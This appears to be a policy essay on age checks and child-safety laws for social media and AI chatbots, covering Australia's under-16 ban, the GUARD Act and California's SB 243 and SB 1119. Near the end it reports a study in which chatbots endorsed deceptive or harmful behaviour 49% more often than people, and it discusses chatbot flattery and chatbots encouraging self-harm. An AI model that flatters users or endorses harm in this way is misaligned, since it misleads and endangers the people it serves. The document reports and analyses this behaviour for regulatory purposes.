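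Facial age estimation can easily tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it is much worse at telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which a limit of 16 requires. Retries also make it easier for underage users to pass. If a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, after five attempts and 89% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, because the face stays the same, though the lighting and angle change. Vendors recommend a maximum of five attempts, but eSafety found platforms that allowed ten or more.

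Identity documents are more accurate, but collecting them creates a risk that they will leak. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

The medical article *Connected or chained by social media* recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which several European countries already have. A trusted body confirms a person's age once, and the person's phone can then prove to any website that its owner is over 16 without revealing a name or birthday. This would solve most of the privacy problem, though a child could still borrow the phone.

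### When a third of the suspected minors are adults

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and its age predictor catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 flagged users are adults.

The predictor gives each user a score, and the company chooses the cutoff above which it treats someone as a minor. The middle row of the table below repeats the earlier example, and the other two rows use invented error rates for a stricter and a looser setting.

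| Score needed to flag a user | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches 7,000 more minors but wrongly flags 90,000 more adults as minors, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. That may be acceptable if the adults only lose access to sexual content until they verify their age with a selfie, but it is much harder to defend if they lose their accounts. A law that bans minors therefore needs a more accurate check than a law that gives them a safer version of the product.

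The selfie check also allows some minors the system had caught to pass as adults. If half of the 90,000 minors caught at the middle setting take the selfie and a fifth of those pass, another 9,000 minors get the adult version. This raises the number the system fails to protect from 10,000 to 19,000.

### The under-13 line in American law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services, including chatbots and social media, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The law does not ban these children from using the services, but many companies found it simpler to exclude them than to contact their parents.

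The law applies to services aimed at children and to services that actually know a particular user is under 13. A general service that never checks ages can therefore say it did not know. This gives companies a reason not to check, which helps explain why the age limit of 13 has been so weak in practice.

### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms in Australia, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can face large fines, but children and parents do not. Children can still watch videos without logging in.

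By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number does not reliably show how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and some of them were inactive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect and from March and April 2026. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). That measure includes children who browsed without logging in or used somebody else's profile.

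Other studies found similar results. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents for three months after the law began. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to EducationHQ's *Australia’s social media age restrictions showing limited early impact*, although about two-thirds had encountered an age check.

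The figure that newspapers quote most often, that seven in ten underage children kept their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, is misleading because it counts only children who already had an account on the platform in question. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) repeats the figure, which comes from a survey of 898 parents. In the same survey, the share of all children with an account on any platform fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a larger drop than the children themselves reported.

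Most of the children who kept an account did not need a sophisticated way around the age limit. Half of them (50.2%) said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had checked and got their age wrong. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, or had help from a parent. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

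The researcher Amrit Kaur Purba concluded in a commentary quoted in the Psychiatric News article *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". So far Australia has mostly tested what happens when platforms check ages badly. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, but four in five were still using the platforms, so this does not show that leaving them would make no difference. There is also no comparison group, because the law took effect for the whole country at once.

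One result does support the network-effects argument. The share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer children thought that those without it were missing out. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. The changes were modest, but they came while most accounts were still open.

There were also drawbacks. A third of parents did not know their child had used social media in the past four weeks, up from 23.3% before the law. Some use moved elsewhere, as children spent more time on messaging apps and online games, and the share using Reddit, which is itself restricted, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%.

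The government has responded by toughening the law. A bill announced in June proposed to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October eSafety's guidance listed a maximum of A$109.2 million. That month the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was using new powers to prepare a case against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not yet filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The platforms say they are complying. Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts, partly by using AI to look in posts for clues such as birthday parties and school grades.

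Australia's High Court has yet to decide whether to strike down the law. On 3 and 4 November 2026 it heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. Both argue that the limit violates the freedom of political communication implied in the country's constitution.

Other governments moved toward age limits before the results were in. By February 2026, France, Spain and Greece had said they would pursue bans, and Britain was considering one, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Denmark proposed a limit of 15 that parents could waive, but the waiver may bring back the pressure on families that a common limit is meant to remove. Norway planned to send a bill to parliament by the end of 2026 and expected it to cover the game platform Roblox as well as TikTok and Snapchat.

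### The GUARD Act

The closest American counterpart for AI is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with bipartisan support. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require every chatbot to tell users that it is not human and has no professional credentials. According to K-12 Dive, companies would also have to verify the age of all chatbot users, and could face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence for sexual content or encouragement of violence aimed at minors. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the new crimes would apply only to companies that act knowingly, so a company would not commit one merely because its age check failed to identify a minor.

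The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*). The full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027. The ban would begin 180 days after the president signed the bill.

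*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, objects that the bill would in effect keep children off chatbots entirely. It describes an AI companion as a chatbot designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Good tutoring programs and ChatGPT both do at least two of these things. Civil-liberties groups have also called the wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Hawley answers that the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and companies could still offer age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* quotes him calling its approach "very modest".

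The objection about definitions is good, because a cautious company facing criminal penalties would probably block minors from anything that might count as a companion. ITIF's complaint that the bill excludes parents is stronger for AI companions than for social media, where network effects favour a common rule. But the RAND survey suggests that many parents would not know about the conversations they were meant to supervise.

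### The companies' own limits

AI companies have set different age limits without a law requiring them to, and how well those limits work depends on how well the companies check users' ages. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13, while Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after the families' lawsuits.

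OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction*, the model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, and how their use changes over time. OpenAI moves suspected minors to a version with more safeguards instead of shutting them out, which suits a method that makes many mistakes. Adults misclassified as minors can send a selfie or an ID to Persona, a contractor. OpenAI says in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or a predicted age.

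Adults soon complained of being stuck in the teenage version of ChatGPT (TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*), and YouTube's similar system had already misidentified many adults as minors (Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026)). The complaints show that OpenAI's age-prediction model makes mistakes, but not how often. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the share of minors the model misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags.

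OpenAI also wants the law to require age assurance. It supports "privacy-preserving" checks in its policy agenda, and in September it endorsed SB 1119, a California bill that would require age assurance for companion chatbots, among other duties. This position fits both of the usual explanations, concern for safety and commercial self-interest. A company has to know which users are minors to protect them, and a company that has already paid for an age predictor loses little when a law makes its smaller rivals buy one.

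### Schools

Schools can set an age limit without any of this technology because they know their pupils' ages. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

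These rules restrict tutoring and homework tools more than the late-night conversations that led to the lawsuits, because a school district cannot control what a pupil does on a personal phone at home. They are better seen as a policy on how children should learn than as protection against companion chatbots.

### Why Meta wants app stores to check

Meta says there should be "a single reliable age signal" from the operating system or app store. In March 2025, Meta, Snap and X welcomed Utah's app-store law, the first of its kind. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws within months. These laws require Apple and Google to establish each account holder's age, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age category.

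Meta's argument has merit. A family would prove a child's age once instead of separately to twenty apps, and fewer companies would hold the documents. The arrangement is also convenient for Meta, because Apple and Google would do the work and take much of the blame for mistakes.

Apple objects that an app store would have to collect sensitive information from everyone, including an adult who only wants a weather app. Google objects that the laws would send children's ages to developers who don't need them. Both companies would also bear the cost. Google preferred a California law under which the person who sets up a device enters the user's age without proving it. That law was signed in October 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Meta supported it too. This method requires much less data, but a parent, or a teenager who sets up the phone alone, can enter the wrong age.

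Apple already lets an app ask for the age range associated with a device. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that some platforms had not used this feature or were still considering it, though some of them had campaigned for years for app stores to do more. A company that wants the law to require an age signal should be willing to use one that is already available. eSafety did not name the platforms, so its finding is not evidence against Meta in particular.

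An app-store age check would not have closed the biggest gap in Australia's age limit, because a child who watches in a browser without logging in doesn't use the app store.

### Privacy and anonymity

An age check must test adults to find children, so most of the people who lose privacy are adults, not the children the law protects. The loss of privacy can also discourage lawful use. *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses* examined Britain's age checks for pornography. Some participants said that verification made their visits feel traceable. Some avoided the sites that checked, and others used VPNs or foreign sites.

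People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. A person who wants to ask about an abusive partner or a possible pregnancy may not ask if the service first wants a passport, even if another company deletes the image within a week. A service that asks everyone for proof of age will therefore lose some of the users who most need to stay anonymous. Predicting age from behavior avoids the passport check for most users, but it requires the company to study how they behave.

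### What American courts allow

In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In earlier cases the Court had reviewed comparable laws under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that no less restrictive rule would work. But here six of the nine justices applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the three dissenters that adults do have a right to see it and that strict scrutiny should apply.

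The ruling does not settle whether a state can require age checks for other kinds of content. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have a right to most of the same speech as adults. Social media and chatbots mostly carry speech that children have a right to.

Courts have let states enforce some age-check and age-limit laws for social media and app stores, and have blocked others. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce, while the case continued, a law requiring age checks and parental consent, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. In December a federal judge blocked the Texas app-store law days before it was due to take effect, and compared it to making every bookshop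 check the age of every customer at the door.

Under these rulings, the GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content have the best chance of surviving, since they resemble the law in *Paxton*. The ban on emotional companions is more vulnerable because it would restrict lawful conversation for 17-year-olds and require proof of age from every adult who wants to use a chatbot. The government's best defence would be that a companion's manner is a product feature rather than speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*.

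## Design duties, audits and parental controls

A law can also let teenagers stay on a service but require the company to change its design. Such design duties can work with less accurate age checks than a ban needs. But the regulator has to judge whether a feed or a chatbot is safe enough, which is harder than checking who uses it.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The main American attempt to impose a duty of care on social media platforms is the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced in 2022. Platforms would have to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. If a platform's own tests showed that autoplay kept many 14-year-olds up past midnight, the platform would have to act, even though no rule mentions autoplay. The duty would also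 cover features invented later.

The main objection is that the duty is vague, so platforms may hide helpful posts about depression along with the harmful ones. The sponsors replied that the duty concerns design and leaves minors free to search for what they like. They also left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so that state attorneys general could not use it against speech they disliked. These changes helped, but design and content are hard to separate in a recommendation system because its function is to choose posts.

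The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. House Republican leaders shared the worry about free speech. The version House Republicans released in December 2025 dropped the duty of care and would override state laws on the subject, while the Senate's version would let states set stricter rules.

Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the Senate bill. NetChoice, a trade association whose members then included Snap, X, Meta and Google, opposed it. Snap and X gave up little by endorsing the bill while paying an association that fought it.

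### California's design code in court

California passed a design code for children in 2022, modelled on a British one. The law required companies to write a report on how a feature might harm children, and a plan to reduce the harm, before launching any feature that children were likely to use. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the reports, reasoning that the state was making companies form opinions about harmful content and then act as its censors. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

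A narrower California law has fared better in court. SB 976 bars platforms from knowingly giving a minor an addictive feed without a parent's consent, and from sending minors notifications during school hours or late at night, according to *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction* (California Governor's Office, 2024). A judge blocked the limits on notifications, but in September 2025 an appeals court let most of the limits on feeds stand.

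### Britain and the European Union

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required online services to assess and reduce risks to children if children are likely to use them. Platforms must keep the most harmful material, including content that promotes suicide, out of children's feeds. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its early fines were much smaller. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring a request for information and a pornography company £1 million that December for weak age checks, but neither case tested whether a feed was safe for children.

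The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks of their design every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges and poor transparency.

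Two cases against TikTok show that regulators can establish that a risk assessment is missing much faster than they can show that one is wrong. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users to watch videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and within four months TikTok had promised never to bring them back to the EU. The Commission had also opened an investigation into TikTok's main app in February 2024. Even with yearly audits, it took two years to reach a preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations made the app addictive, which TikTok disputed.

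### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the law's duties in *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to anyone, adult or child, without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.

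If the company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The broad definition of a companion chatbot covers any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions that include customer service and video game characters. According to the committee, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can qualify.

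AB 1064, which passed the legislature in the same session, was much stricter. It would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation. Legislators had already narrowed it to meet the opposition's concerns, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

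Newsom had a point about the wording, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm once in 100,000 conversations is still foreseeably capable of it, and no developer can promise a rate of zero. SB 243 instead requires reasonable measures, so a company that tried hard and failed once has a defence. But "reasonable" can also excuse a company whose chatbot fails often, if its rivals' chatbots do too. Legislators could avoid both problems by setting a maximum failure rate on a standard test, but there is no agreed test.

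Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on industry pressure in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. OpenAI's lobbyists were among the bill's opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a rival one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense's contained new bans. Both measures provided that the one with more votes would prevail.

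On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance and banned both targeted advertising to children and sharing their data without a parent's consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, used Benioff's argument to promote it: "we can't make the same mistake we did with social media".

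LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two other child-safety groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, wrote that the measure's protections covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED pointed out that once voters had approved the measure, changing it would take two-thirds of the legislature. The Electronic Privacy Information Center joined a coalition that in March asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) said it limited families' ability to sue, and the coalition argued in its letter that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules".

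Bennett's objection is the most important because the measure would have locked in moderate rules, much as a federal law overriding state laws would.

The measure never reached voters. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, verified by 25 June, according to Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, and legislators used its framework as the starting point for two bills, one of which became SB 1119.

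### Eleven days with a duty of care

SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026, the day after Lehane published OpenAI's formal endorsement. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom must have signed it, because he had until the end of the month to act and an unsigned bill would not have become law before then.

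The final text of SB 1119 is weaker than the one legislators had two weeks earlier. Amendments on 17 August added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, and amendments on 28 August removed it. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* lists both sets of amendments, and CalMatters publishes the successive versions.

| | Before 28 August | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
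| General duty of care | Yes | No |
| Telling a linked parent | Within 12 hours of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable, only for a credible and imminent threat, and the company may offer a direct line to a crisis service instead |
| First audit of existing chatbots | By July 2027 | By January 2029 |
| Who sees the full audit report | The attorney general, and researchers with permission | The attorney general, on request and for cause |
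| Punitive damages for families | Yes | No |
| Expressing emotional attachment to a child | Prohibited | Not listed, though simulated romance still is |

OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), has the same date as the second set of amendments. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke, and it is unclear whether OpenAI caused any of the changes. Trade associations led by the state's chamber of commerce had also pressed for amendments. In April, CalChamber (2026) complained that some duties seemed to cover adults and that "harm" was hard to define.

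The remaining provisions still make up the most detailed American law on the subject. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. A company will have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce the ones it finds. The law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and offering flattery out of proportion to the context. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million, compared with the $1 million maximum for breaking California's law on frontier models.

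The audits are the weakest part. The company picks and pays its own auditor, as it would under OpenAI's federal plan, although the fee cannot depend on the result. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a cost, but it also covers small makers of companion chatbots, the companies that lawsuits are least able to deter.

SB 1119 may also leave a gap between the old duties and the new ones. It deletes the duties in SB 243 that apply only to known minors. Unless something else delays the deletion, it takes effect in January 2027, six months before most of the replacements. During those six months, no California law would require break reminders for children, though the crisis protocol would remain.

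### Settings that only a parent can change

For users under 18, SB 1119 switches off notifications and limits use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. It also switches off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, although 16- and 17-year-olds can have it if the company adds safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

This reverses the usual arrangement on social media, where parents have to find the controls and turn them on, and few do. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. If parents respond the same way to chatbot controls, nearly every teenager who uses a chatbot will use it with the default settings.

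Under the default limit, a 17-year-old who spends two hours revising chemistry with a chatbot will lose access for the evening unless a parent has linked an account. Sarah Kreps saw this problem in applying social-media limits to a tool that teenagers also use for schoolwork. A limit on late-night or emotional conversations would fit the evidence better, but the company would have to classify every conversation to apply it.

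### A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts

Suppose a 15-year-old has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for a month. One night, 50 minutes into a conversation, she tells it that she has been having suicidal thoughts.

Under SB 243, the chatbot has to refer her to a crisis line or text service, whatever age she gave at sign-up. If the company knows she is a minor, it must also have told her she is talking to AI. The three-hour break reminder is not due yet. The company has no duty to tell her parents or check what the chatbot says next, beyond following its own protocol.

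Under SB 1119, a child's phone will normally have supplied her age range to the chatbot company. If the company cannot determine her age, it has to give every user the children's protections. The chatbot may not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support or discourage her from talking to an adult. It has to refer her to a crisis service, and the company then has to decide whether there is a "credible and imminent threat" that she will harm herself.

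If the company decides that there is not, the referral is enough. Otherwise, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, unless that would put her in serious danger, and tell her it is doing so. Or it can give her a direct connection to 988, the American crisis line, or a similar service. A company that chooses the second option does not have to tell her parents, even if they have linked their account.

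The law does not require the company to tell a parent about the warning. But if the company learns from her conversations that she has seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

A teenager who expects a chatbot to alert her parents may say nothing, and for some teenagers the parent is the danger. Alerts will also often be wrong. If a million teenagers use a chatbot and 1,500 are at risk in a given week, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will send 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the false alerts fall to about 1,000, which is still more than four in ten of all alerts. Still, most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. In imminent cases, I would rather the law required an alert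 to a linked parent who is safe to tell, as well as the crisis line.

The one-hour session limit is also a problem because the law makes no exception for a crisis. A user who discloses one 50 minutes into a session has only ten minutes left. A careful company will connect her to a person before ending the conversation, but the legislature should have required this.

If the company breaks these rules and she is harmed as a result, her family can sue for actual damages. For emotional harm, they have to show serious distress. They would still have to prove causation, but a missing referral is much easier to show a jury than a defective design.

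### OpenAI's agenda and what the groups wanted

OpenAI set out a youth safety agenda in June 2026, much of which matches SB 1119. It includes age assurance, risk assessments, parental controls, crisis referrals, limits on advertising and independent audits. The agenda is more protective than the law in one respect, because it asks for timely notifications to parents "when appropriate" in addition to referrals.

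The agenda does not mention a right for families to sue, default time limits or a general duty of care. OpenAI's August letter also omits the right to sue from its list of provisions the company supports, and it defends memory as a way to notice worrying patterns over time. This defense has some merit, because a chatbot without access to earlier conversations cannot detect that a child is getting worse. But SB 1119 already allows companies to keep information needed for a child's safety.

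The advocates wanted more power for people outside the company. They got a right to sue, but without punitive damages. The law covers psychological harm only if it is severe, so CITED's complaint about the ballot measure partly applies to the law too. Encode and Children Now supported the bill in July while asking legislators to strengthen it, but later amendments mostly weakened it.

OpenAI's support is moderately good evidence of sincerity. Its teen accounts already had break reminders and parental controls, so the company could meet many of the duties cheaply. But the two-hour limit and the per-child penalties could be expensive for it, and it had opposed AB 1064 a year earlier.

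### New York, the FTC and Congress

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects users of all ages. A company must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It must also remind users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

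Other states have had mixed results. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists one that failed in Alabama and another that Arizona's governor vetoed in 2026 after both chambers passed it.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The order is part of a general study, not an accusation of lawbreaking. The FTC used the same power to order information from social-media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, it would publish its chatbot findings in 2029.

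Members of Congress have also introduced milder bills than the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The SAFE Bots Act would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, offer crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours, but it would override state laws on the same matters. In California, it could replace a two-hour limit with a suggested break after three hours. The CHAT Act would require companies to get a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot, and to inform parents of any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. With the detector in the example above, parents would receive thousands of false alerts a week.

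| Duty | Social media | Chatbots | Enforcer | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | In SB 1119 for 11 days | FTC, under the Senate bill | Not law in either case |
| Risk assessment | EU and UK laws; California's design code | SB 1119, before release | European Commission; Ofcom; California prosecutors | TikTok withdrew its rewards; a court blocked California's code; SB 1119's duty starts in July 2027 |
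| Independent audit | EU law, every year | SB 1119, every two years | European Commission; California prosecutors | Investigations still needed in the EU; first chatbot audits due by 2029 |
| Limits on compulsive use | California's SB 976 | Breaks in SB 243; time limits in SB 1119 | California's attorney general and other prosecutors; users, under SB 243 | A court blocked SB 976's limits on notifications and let most of those on feeds stand |
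| Suicide and self-harm | UK law keeps harmful content out of children's feeds | SB 243, New York's law and SB 1119 | Ofcom; users and families; state officials | No outcome data from California before July 2027 |

### From feeds to conversations

OpenAI told Newsom that SB 1119 was written on the understanding that "AI is not social media". Padilla, who co-wrote the bill, said it would "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". Each description fits parts of the bill. Its rules on notifications, time limits and targeted advertising come almost directly from social-media regulation, and they work well for AI because an inspector with a test account can check compliance in an afternoon.

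Testing chatbots against the new list of prohibited behaviour is hard because a chatbot can answer one question well and still go wrong over a long conversation. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 50 replies in an evening are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real replies are not independent, and a chatbot that has started to agree with a distressed user may keep doing so, which could make things worse. Auditors therefore need long simulated conversations, including some in which an imaginary teenager only hints at the problem.

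A rule against chatbot flattery needs a standard of comparison, such as people's answers, since a tutor should sometimes praise a pupil. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 study in *Science* that compared chatbots' answers with people's and found that the chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often. A regulator could make the same comparison using teenagers' questions and set a limit on the gap. Users trusted the flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them again, so competition alone is unlikely to reduce flattery.

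SB 1119 may also face a court challenge because its risk assessments resemble the reports that led courts to block California's design code. The state can argue that a chatbot company is assessing its own product's behaviour, not other people's posts, but that argument depends on whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, which is unsettled.

A chatbot could pass every test and still leave children lonelier or more dependent, and only research that follows real users over time can detect that. The August amendments removed researchers' access to the audit reports. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data without identifying users.
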